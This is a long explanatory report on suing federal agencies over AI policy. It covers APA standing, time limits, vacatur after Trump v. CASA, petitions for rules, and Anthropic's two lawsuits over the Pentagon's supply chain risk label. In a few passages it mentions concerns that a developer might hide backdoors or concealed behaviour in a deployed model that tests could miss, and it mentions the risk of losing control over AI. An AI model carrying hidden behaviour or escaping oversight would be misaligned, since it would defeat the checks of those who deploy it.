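An agency may have to take public comments on a program even if it calls the program voluntary. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Labor Department program for workplaces with high injury rates. Employers could join by adopting safety measures stricter than the law required, which made an inspection much less likely, while those that declined could expect to be inspected. The court held that the department had in effect issued a binding rule and should have taken comments first. Courts have treated guidance the same way when agency staff enforced it as if it were law.

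The AI framework would resemble that program if officials punished developers for staying out, and there are some signs of pressure. The Commerce Department's letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for some users also noted Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases. On the same day, another developer, which Protect Democracy identifies as OpenAI, limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, calling this a "short-term step". Any company that saw Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening has a strong reason to volunteer. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Taft, predicts that taking part may become an industry norm.

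A court would need more than an industry norm, however, because companies often follow voluntary standards that customers or insurers expect them to meet. The letter also came before the framework existed, so the government can fairly describe it as a response to a particular security flaw. No public evidence shows that officials threatened a developer for declining a review. The case would change if a message showed an official making approval a condition of release, or if the government sent a new export letter to a company that had just refused to take part.

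The government could also invoke the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions, which removes the duty to take comments but still allows judicial review. ECRA's exemption is broader, but the government could not easily claim it for a framework that the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security designed together, unless it also claimed to be acting under the export law. Its choice of legal authority could therefore decide whether a court can review the framework. Protect Democracy's FOIA suit has so far failed to uncover that choice, among other things.

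Developers in the scheme are unlikely to sue. A better plaintiff would be a security company that lost business because officials chose its rivals instead as trusted partners. But as Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify," and the company would need to know the criteria officials used.

### Speed against review

The case for acting without comments is strongest when the danger is a specific flaw. If someone has found a way to make a model write working attacks on unknown software flaws, a public notice explaining the problem would alert attackers to it, and a 30-day comment period would leave the model exposed throughout. The Commerce Department acted in one evening and reversed itself in less than three weeks, while a formal rule might have taken a year to issue and as long to remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued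 that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous. He also asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in Lawfare.

Anthropic had no chance to comment on the June letter and learned of the decision when it had to comply. The department banned foreigners from using the models. Nobody could check customers' nationality in time, so the ban also cut off every American customer, including people who used the models to find and fix security flaws. Officials might have foreseen this if they had asked Anthropic how it would carry out the order.

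Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favoritism. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected the government of singling the company out. Commerce may have had a good technical reason to treat Anthropic's models differently, but nobody outside could check. Private warnings from other companies add to the problem, because a competitor could use them against a rival's product without defending its evidence in public. Rozenshtein called the directive "standardless". According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

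The security argument justifies withholding the method of attack, but not the legal basis, the threshold for action or the conditions for lifting a control, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. If emergency letters expired after a few weeks unless the department published its reasons, it could still act almost as quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also, without a new law, publish the technical limits that concern it under 0Y521, an existing holding category in its export list. Such a control would still be exempt from the APA, but developers could read it before they released a model.

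## Suing to block a rule or to force one

Companies and groups can challenge most federal decisions on AI under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), though export controls are an unusual exception. Challengers can ask a judge to cancel a rule or to make an agency write one. Lawyers commonly say that getting a rule cancelled is easier.

### Who can sue

A federal judge will dismiss a case unless the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court order would probably fix. A developer that must file safety test reports under the imaginary testing rule has standing because of the cost of the reports.

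A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members don't have to take part individually. The association should name an affected member in a sworn statement. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against an environmental group that argued, in effect, that some of its many members were bound to be affected.

Advocacy groups have a harder time showing standing to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a suit by anti-abortion doctors and medical associations who objected that the Food and Drug Administration had made an abortion pill too easy to get. The doctors did not prescribe the pill, and the Court held that an organization cannot give itself standing by spending money to oppose a policy. An AI safety group that publishes reports on a weak testing rule is in much the same position, so it needs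 a member with an injury of its own, such as a hospital whose network an attacker broke into with a model the rule should have covered. A group can sue over its own refused FOIA request, however, because the refusal counts as an injury, which is one reason advocacy groups bring so many records cases.

### Whether the action is final, and which court

The plaintiff also needs a final agency action, which rules out suits over requests for information, most voluntary frameworks and the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so a plaintiff challenging an executive order has to wait for an agency to carry it out and then sue that agency.

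A company can usually sue as soon as a rule is final, without first breaking it and waiting for a fine, and can sometimes sue over an agency letter. In 2012 the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an EPA order to restore a wetland on their building lot, because penalties were mounting while they waited.

A case usually starts in a federal district court, and the plaintiff can choose the district where it is based, where the agency sits or where the events took place. Business groups have often chosen Texas, while opponents of the Trump administration have often chosen Maryland, Massachusetts or California. Congress requires some challenges, including those to FCC orders and the FTC's trade regulation rules, to start in a federal appeals court. If challengers file quickly in several circuits, a random draw decides which court hears the case. In 2024 the draw sent the challenges to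 the FCC's revived net neutrality rules to the appeals court in Cincinnati, which struck them down in January 2025. Challenges to a federal reporting standard for AI models, which President Trump asked the FCC to consider, would also start in an appeals court.

A plaintiff who sues in the wrong court can lose the case. When two statutes might apply, careful lawyers file two suits, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's supply chain label.

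### Corner Post and the six-year limit

The general time limit for an APA suit is six years. Until 2024, most appeals courts counted from the day the agency issued the rule. That year the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* that the six years run from the plaintiff's own injury. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court’s Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) summarizes the case. The Federal Reserve had capped debit card fees in 2011. Corner Post, a truck stop that opened in 2018, thought the cap too high and joined a lawsuit over it in 2021. The lower courts dismissed the case as late, but under the Supreme Court's reading Corner Post still had time, because the rule could not have injured it before it opened.

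The truck stop had joined a lawsuit by two trade associations whose own claims were too old. If an agency issued the testing rule in 2027, an AI trade association could likewise challenge it in 2035 by suing alongside a start-up that had just trained its first large model. Justice Jackson warned in dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits" against agencies. Corner Post's late suit has succeeded so far. In August 2025 the trial judge vacated the fee cap, 14 years after the Federal Reserve adopted it, but put the order on hold during an appeal.

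Crowell & Moring points out that a late challenger can still lose, especially if a court has already upheld the rule. The decision also leaves shorter limits in place where Congress has set them. For example, any plaintiff challenging an FCC order has 60 days from the order to sue. Supporters of a safety rule therefore have a good reason to want a statute with its own deadline.

### Emergency relief or a full judgment

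A company that can wait for a ruling can go straight to summary judgment on the administrative record. That often takes a year or more, and the company has to comply with the rule in the meantime. If complying is expensive, it will want one of two temporary orders.

A *stay* under section 705 of the APA postpones the rule, while a *preliminary injunction* forbids officials to enforce it. For both, the judge weighs the four factors that applied to Protect Democracy's request for an injunction. A stay requires no security, but a plaintiff who wins an injunction normally has to post some in case the order turns out to be wrong. Trump told government lawyers in March 2025 to insist on it.

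Courts can grant stays quickly. On July 16, 2026, a federal judge suspended parts of a health insurance rule that the administration had finalized that spring, as Parduhn (2026) reported in *Judge stays Trump administration policies set to shrink ACA marketplaces*. But asking for a stay is risky, because a judge who refuses one has usually said why the plaintiff will probably lose. A developer with a decent but complicated argument may do better to ask for a fast schedule instead of a stay.

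### The grounds, and how to prove them

Plaintiffs usually plead every ground they can, but the work differs:

- **No authority.** The plaintiff argues from the text of the statute and rarely needs evidence. Since *Loper Bright* the judge decides independently what the text means.
- **Missing procedure.** The plaintiff lays the notice, the docket and the final rule side by side, finds what the agency left out, and explains what it would have told the agency if it had had the chance. Without that last part a judge may call the error harmless.
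- **Bad reasoning.** The plaintiff points to a comment, study or alternative that was before the agency and shows that the agency gave no sensible answer, or that it reversed an earlier position without explaining why.

The claim that an agency acted arbitrarily is often the most useful one against an AI rule, because testing methods change so fast that some study in the docket will probably contradict the agency's choice of test. Winning on it is also the weakest kind of victory, because the agency can often reissue the rule with better reasons, whereas a ruling that it lacked authority ends the matter unless Congress acts.

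### Remedies after Trump v. CASA

The APA doesn't provide money damages, so Legion LegalTech could not have recovered what it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable. However, small companies and nonprofits that win can often make the government pay their legal fees.

The usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels a rule. A judge may cancel only the unlawful parts, as when one vacated most of a 2025 rule on health insurance enrollment. Parduhn (2026) wrote in *Judge vacates most of controversial 2025 ACA enrollment, eligibility rule* that the ruling changed less than it appeared to because Congress had already written many of the same provisions into law. A judge may also send a rule back and leave it in force while the agency fixes it. A safety group that finds a testing rule too weak should ask for this, since vacatur would leave it with no rule.

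Until 2025 many plaintiffs also asked for nationwide injunctions, which barred officials from applying a policy to anyone. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against these by six votes to three in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about Trump's order on birthright citizenship. The Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give complete relief to the plaintiffs who sued. It did not decide whether judges may still vacate a rule for everyone under the APA.

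Whether a court can block a rule for everyone depends partly on the meaning of "set aside" in section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that violates the act. On the traditional view, described by the Congressional Research Service (2025), a rule that a court has set aside, or vacated, loses all legal effect, so the agency can't enforce it against anyone. The competing view is that the court merely disregards the rule in the case before it. The Supreme Court could have settled the dispute in *United States v. Texas* (2023) but left it open. After *CASA*, plaintiffs have more reason to seek vacatur, but its legal basis looks less secure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*.

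Lower courts have mostly kept the traditional view:

- Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *CASA* helped them. He wrote that judges could still grant the "functional equivalent of a universal injunction" by setting aside a rule.
- Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* covers a decision that quoted him and held that vacatur need not stop at the plaintiffs.
- The appeals court in Boston refused to limit APA relief to the members whom an association had identified, which matters to any trade group that would prefer not to name its members.
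- The appeals court in San Francisco noted that *CASA* had not dealt with the APA, according to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*.

A brief posted by Docket Alarm makes a good case for vacatur, in which a court cancels a rule. It argues that canceling a rule is like revoking a court order: it may change how people behave, but it doesn't order anyone to do anything, so there is nothing to tailor to particular plaintiffs. The best reply is that one district judge out of hundreds can cancel a national policy, so opponents only have to win once. Several conservative justices have doubted the practice. In Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law*, Nicholas Bagley, a University of Michigan law professor who is critical of vacatur, said the question seemed to cry out for Supreme Court review.

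On October 14, 2026, the administration asked for that review in *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*. In August the federal appeals court in New Orleans had ruled for doctors in the case and struck down part of a formula that insurers use to settle out-of-network medical charges, according to Parduhn (2026), in *5th Circuit strikes down No Surprises billing benchmark in win for providers*. The administration asked the justices whether the APA authorizes universal vacatur and, if so, when. It argues that relief should generally reach only the parties to a suit, IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts to Their Proper Role'* (2026).

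The doctors' response was due on November 13, and the Court had apparently not said by early December whether it would hear the case. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) puts the odds that it will at 76%, against a usual rate of about 4%. The 76% comes from the website's own statistical model, but the justices do take a large share of the government's petitions. Judges can go on vacating rules until the Court decides the case, which could happen by the summer of 2027 if it accepts the petition by mid-January.

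If courts accept the government's argument that they can't vacate rules, advocacy groups would lose far more than developers. A developer mainly needs the testing rule not to apply to itself, so an order limited to the parties is enough, though its competitors would have to sue too or join the trade association that did. An advocacy group gets almost nothing from such an order, because the rule it opposes regulates someone else. Justice Kavanaugh made this point in *Corner Post*. The Federal Reserve's cap on debit-card fees bound banks, so the truck stop challenging it could obtain relief only because courts can vacate rules.

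### Petitioning for a rule, then suing over the answer

People who want a rule need an agency decision they can challenge, so they start by petitioning for the rule under section 553(e). A good petition contains the proposed text, the statute that authorizes it, evidence of the harm and an estimate of the cost, because these go into the administrative record if the petitioner sues. If the agency refuses, it must promptly notify the petitioner and briefly explain why.

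An agency's refusal of a rulemaking petition is final action, so the petitioner can sue. Judges review these refusals very leniently, since agencies have to choose what to work on. The main exception is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The EPA had turned down a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it thought regulating then would be unwise. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to base its answer on the statutory question of whether the gases endanger the public. An AI petitioner therefore has a stronger case under a law that requires the agency to act once it makes a particular finding. Section 5 of the FTC Act contains no such duty, and the Defense Production Act gives the president powers without requiring their use.

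Silence is worse than refusal, because the petitioner has no reasons to attack. A court can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but only by taking a specific action that the law requires, such as answering the petition. A judge cannot order an agency to make AI safe. To decide whether a delay is unreasonable, courts use six factors from a 1984 case against the FCC:

1. The agency's pace must follow some rule of reason.
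2. If Congress has set a timetable, that may supply the rule.
3. Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than when only money is.
4. The court considers what the agency would have to put aside.
5. It considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It does not need to find bad faith.

A petition for the testing rule would do well on the third and fifth factors if the petitioner can show real danger. It would do badly on the second, since Congress has set no timetable for AI safety rules. The fourth factor often decides cases, and an agency with a handful of AI specialists could plausibly tell a judge that they are all needed for other work. The appeals court in Washington said in 2004 that a reasonable time is typically weeks or months, not years, but judges have often accepted delays of years.

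### Public Citizen and the deepfake petition

On May 16, 2023, ahead of the 2024 election, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to address deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, audio or video of things that never happened. The group relied on a statute that bars a candidate from fraudulently posing as another candidate or party in a way that damages them. It wanted the commission to make clear that this ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content.

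The commission has six seats, and no more than three may go to one party. In June it split 3–3 on whether to publish the petition for comment, so the petition was not published. One objection was that the petition had not identified which regulation should be changed. The same month, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated a video with apparently AI-made pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. Public Citizen filed a fuller petition in July. The commission voted unanimously in August to publish it and had received more than 2,000 comments by October.

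Nearly a year later, in August 2024, then-chair Sean Cooksey said the commission would not propose rules before the election and argued that it lacked the authority and expertise to regulate AI. In September the commission formally declined to start a rulemaking and instead issued an interpretive rule, under which the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

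Public Citizen therefore got an official reading close to the one it had asked for, though it is easier to withdraw than a regulation. The reading doesn't define a deceptive deepfake or require anyone to label one. It also does little about outside groups, because the ban on posing as an opponent covers only candidates and their agents.

A lawsuit was unlikely to produce a rule at any stage. The FEC's fourteen-month delay was short by the standards of delay cases, though the campaign was nearly over by the time the FEC refused. To challenge the refusal, Public Citizen would have needed an injured plaintiff, most obviously a candidate. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington allowed two members of Congress to challenge FEC rules because lax rules exposed them to unfair competition. Even with a candidate, a win would probably have brought only an order to reconsider, and the commission had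 already said it preferred to decide case by case. In spring 2025 the FEC lost its quorum and could not issue any rule until the Senate confirmed new members. The six-year limit on challenging the refusal runs until September 2030, so a candidate hurt by a deepfake in 2028 could still sue.

### Is blocking easier?

The two aims diverge at nearly every step.

| Step | Blocking the testing rule | Obtaining it |
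|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff** | Any developer that has to comply | Someone whom the absence of the rule injures |
| **Decision to challenge** | The agency publishes it | The plaintiff petitions and waits for a refusal, or for an unreasonable delay |
| **What to show** | One serious flaw | That the agency had a duty to act, or gave reasons the law does not allow |
| **Emergency order** | A stay, sometimes within weeks | Rarely available, since a judge won't write a temporary rule |
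| **Result of winning** | The rule is gone, at least for now | A new answer or a deadline, and the agency may still refuse |
| **Next fight** | The agency may reissue the rule | Industry can sue to block the new rule |

Suits have nevertheless forced agencies to act. Five of the best known appear here, and Public Citizen brought or joined the first two.

| Subject | Petition | Court ruling | Rule |
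|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, in workplaces | 1981 | 1983 | 1984 |
| Hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen, in workplaces | 1993 | 2002 | 2006 |
| Greenhouse gases from cars | 1999 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Lead in household dust | 2009 | 2017 | 2019 |
| The pesticide chlorpyrifos on food | 2007 | 2021 | 2021 |

Four of the five cases took about ten years or longer. These are successes, and such lists leave out petitions that agencies never answered. In the pesticide case, environmental groups needed 14 years to get a new rule. Growers then sued, and a different appeals court vacated the rule about two years later, in 2023. No court appears to have ordered a federal agency to issue a rule on AI.

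Suits to force a rule are more likely to succeed when Congress has set a deadline. Congressional auditors found in 2014 that nine of 32 major rules the EPA issued between mid-2008 and mid-2013 followed settlements of suits over missed deadlines. In those cases Congress had already told the agency to act and by when, so the judge had little to decide. A group that wants AI rules might get more from a statutory deadline than from repeated petitions.

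Blocking a rule is also hard. Agencies have historically won about 70% of challenges to their rules, though the first Trump administration lost or gave up in nearly four of every five, according to New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity. In the billing case, a 2024 panel decision mostly favored the government. The full appeals court threw out that decision when it agreed to rehear the case, as the order in Counsel Stack's *TX Medical Association v. HHS* (2025) records, and the doctors won only in 2026, five years after the rule came out.

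Challengers can also benefit from a change of administration after losing in court. The American Gas Association and its allies challenged Biden-era efficiency rules for gas appliances. An appeals court upheld the rules 2–1 in November 2025, a year after hearing the case. By then the Trump administration considered the rules "factually and legally flawed", and in June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling so that the government could argue its new position, according to Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*. An election can also help people who petition for a rule, but they still need the new officials to spend a year or two writing it.

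Blocking a rule in court is easier than forcing one, but this advantage belongs to whoever is defending the existing position. In summer 2026, judges stopped two of the Trump administration's health insurance rules, and insurance advocates welcomed the rulings. If a federal safety rule for AI ever took effect, its supporters could use the same fast procedures against a repeal. For now there is almost no federal AI safety rule to defend, so the advantage goes to those who want none.

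### Suing over catastrophic AI risk

Executives at leading AI companies increasingly say that their technology could threaten humanity. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* examined whether anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster, and the lawyers it consulted were doubtful.

Suing over a possible loss of control over AI is hard in federal court, because a plaintiff's injury has to be imminent and judges tend to see a danger that everyone on Earth shares equally as a matter for Congress. A small risk can be enough, however. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington accepted a case about an ozone-depleting pesticide, although each person's lifetime chance of an extra skin cancer was perhaps 1 in 200,000, because the environmental group that sued had about half a million members and two to four of them would probably fall ill. The group could calculate this because scientists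 broadly agreed on the odds. Nobody can make a convincing calculation for a loss of control over AI, and an executive's remark that the risk is 10% would not persuade many judges. There is also no agency decision to challenge under the APA, because no agency licenses frontier models.

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They want a court to halt further development of advanced systems (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The APA does not apply because they sued the companies directly. They filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*,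 2026).

The groups' choice of a state court was sensible, because state courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing. In 2023 California's supreme court held that an organization can sue under the state's unfair competition law if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected nearly the same argument a year later in the abortion pill case. The groups still have to persuade a single judge to stop an industry because of harm that has mostly not happened yet, and a narrower order about particular safeguards seems much more likely than a freeze. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI four days later over the Hugging Face attack, has an easier task, because a state enforcing its own consumer laws doesn't need to show that it was injured.

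## Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply chain label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most developed example so far of an AI company suing a federal agency. The company filed two lawsuits over the same events. It won one in California in August 2026 and lost the other in Washington in September.

### From contract terms to a blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told the company to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not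 anticipate what AI surveillance could do.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The government then acted in three steps:

- On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency, in a post on Truth Social, to stop using Anthropic's technology.
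- About an hour later Hegseth posted on X that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He also directed his department to apply the label.
- On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk under two statutes.

The older statute, section 3252 of the military code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more widely. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Department "invoked the rarely used" 2018 act instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

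A company can challenge a section 3252 label in a district court under the APA. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. Because the government had used two statutes, Anthropic had to win both cases to fully remove the label.

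### The APA rulings in California

Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after it sued. She blocked the two posts and the section 3252 label but left the Department free to stop buying Claude. Anthropic had a better chance of an emergency order because it asked to stay eligible for government work rather than to keep its contract. The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

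On August 27 Lin decided the case on the written record. In a 59-page order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

Lin began the APA analysis with Hegseth's post banning business with Anthropic. The government argued that nobody should take the post literally because the secretary plainly had no power to issue such a ban. But Lin held that the post was final agency action, since it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately, and put contractors that ignored it at risk of losing future work. The government then lost the claim because its defense had conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

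Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote that Anthropic's terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto." Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government argued in court that a company that failed to get its way might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing in the record to support that. She wrote that if a secretary could label any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust, the definition would not limit him at all.

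The Department had also skipped required steps. The secretary must decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which measures he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available, and his six identical letters to Congress did not discuss any. The Department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it. He said his office had taken over this work in a reorganization, but he did not show that anyone had amended the regulation.

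The government called these errors harmless. Lin applied a strict test, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result, and she thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information. An agency could easily avoid losing on this ground, since a page on the alternatives and an assessment by the right official would have fixed most of the errors.

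Lin also held that the label was arbitrary and capricious, mainly because the official reasons did not match officials' actions. On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. In April, two months before the Commerce Department's export letter, the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model.

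The government's reasons for the label also changed. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates, and the government eventually said that access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". Lin relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision in which the justices rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived.

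### What the administrative record contained

In an APA case, the agency compiles and certifies the record. The page numbers in the Anthropic record go above 1,500, but many of the pages show agencies cutting off Claude after Trump's post. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth ordered the label.

Michael warned of "backdoors" but did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model that the military was already running. The company submitted sworn evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a deployed copy of Claude, and that the Department tests each new version before using it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. Its other material was no stronger:

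- A contractor's due diligence report, dated February 26, gave no evidence of the risks Michael described.
- Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role" in operations went back to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, company leaders had said the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to the two limits.
- An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Department before it acted that the company had no objection.
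- The government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei attacked the Department. The news article that published it was dated March 4, a day too late to have influenced the decision.

Judges normally ignore evidence from outside the record, but Lin used two exceptions. She admitted Michael's "very close" email because it suggested bad faith, and she considered a technical declaration from Anthropic's head of public sector as background on a subject the record did not cover. The government had little ground to object, since it had added to the record two declarations that Michael wrote after Anthropic sued, and had itself relied on Anthropic's declaration. It also argued that Anthropic should have sent its evidence to the Department, but the company did not see the factual basis for the label until after it sued.

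A company with any warning of a decision should send the agency its technical evidence beforehand, so that officials have to answer it. The Department could also have made a better case. Michael only asserted the danger of a tampered update, but the Department could have supported this fear by adding evidence to the record that tests can miss behavior a developer has deliberately hidden in a model.

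### The constitutional claims and the claim that failed

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a top secret clearance.

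Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. Injury to reputation alone does not trigger this protection, but Anthropic had also lost the right to be considered for federal contracts. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court held that the government must give the company notice and let it respond unless the government shows a particular need for urgency.

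Another APA provision, section 558, bars agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. Anthropic won its claim under this section against nine agencies that had ordered staff to stop using its products, but lost against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

Anthropic lost outright only on its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers by ordering the whole government to drop the company. It had cited several procurement statutes only in passing, and under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. The loss mattered little because Anthropic's other constitutional claims covered the same order.

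Those claims also affected the remedy, because vacatur could cancel Hegseth's ban and the label but not Trump's post. Lin therefore held that Anthropic was also entitled to a permanent injunction barring agencies from carrying out the president's order.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay on March 11. The judges refused on April 8, less than two weeks after Lin granted her injunction, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

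At the argument on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the Department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology, and he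 had not exceeded any limit set by the 2018 act or the Constitution.

Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, and it does not fit her remarks in May, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

### Why the courts disagreed

| | California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (majority) |
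|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
| **Who might cause the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Harm to Anthropic, at the emergency stage in Washington and in the final ruling in California** | Chilled speech and lost eligibility for contracts | Financial loss to one company |
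| **Lack of advance notice** | Unlawful | No reason to set the decision aside |
| **Outcome** | For Anthropic | For the government |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the split. A domestic contractor with a security clearance is hard to call an adversary, but the 2018 act does not require an adversary. "Manipulate" is also a looser word than "subvert". Anthropic complains that the majority's reading gives the secretary power over every contractor without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Frazier (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The objection has some force because "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious code, and judges often interpret a general word by the words around it.

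The judges also disagreed about the skipped procedure. The 2018 act normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency head can postpone these steps if national security urgently requires immediate action, and Hegseth did so. By June 4 the Department had answered Anthropic's request to reconsider, and the company's second petition was soon before the same judges. They may have seen little point in sending the case back to an agency that had already heard the company's side. Lin saw no urgency, so she would not accept a hearing after the punishment.

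The deepest disagreement is over how far judges should defer to the military on national security, though both courts accepted that they owe it some deference. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Rao's description applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic differed from them because it had lost the Department's trust. In Lin's view, a supplier's public insistence on its terms could not justify that distrust. Thayer (2026) defended the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He wrote that a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

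Thayer's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin had left the Department free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a possible saboteur. The majority's reading makes it easier for the Department to treat any developer with a usage policy the same way.

The two rulings can both be in effect. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's decision protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with defense contractors on unrelated work.

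### The amicus briefs

An amicus curiae, or friend of the court, files a brief without being a party to the case. In a federal appeals court, a private group needs the consent of both sides or the court's permission to file one. The brief can normally be at most half as long as a party's, and it must disclose whether a party wrote or paid for it. The D.C. Circuit readily gave permission but refused a one-page brief from an individual and another that arrived too late.

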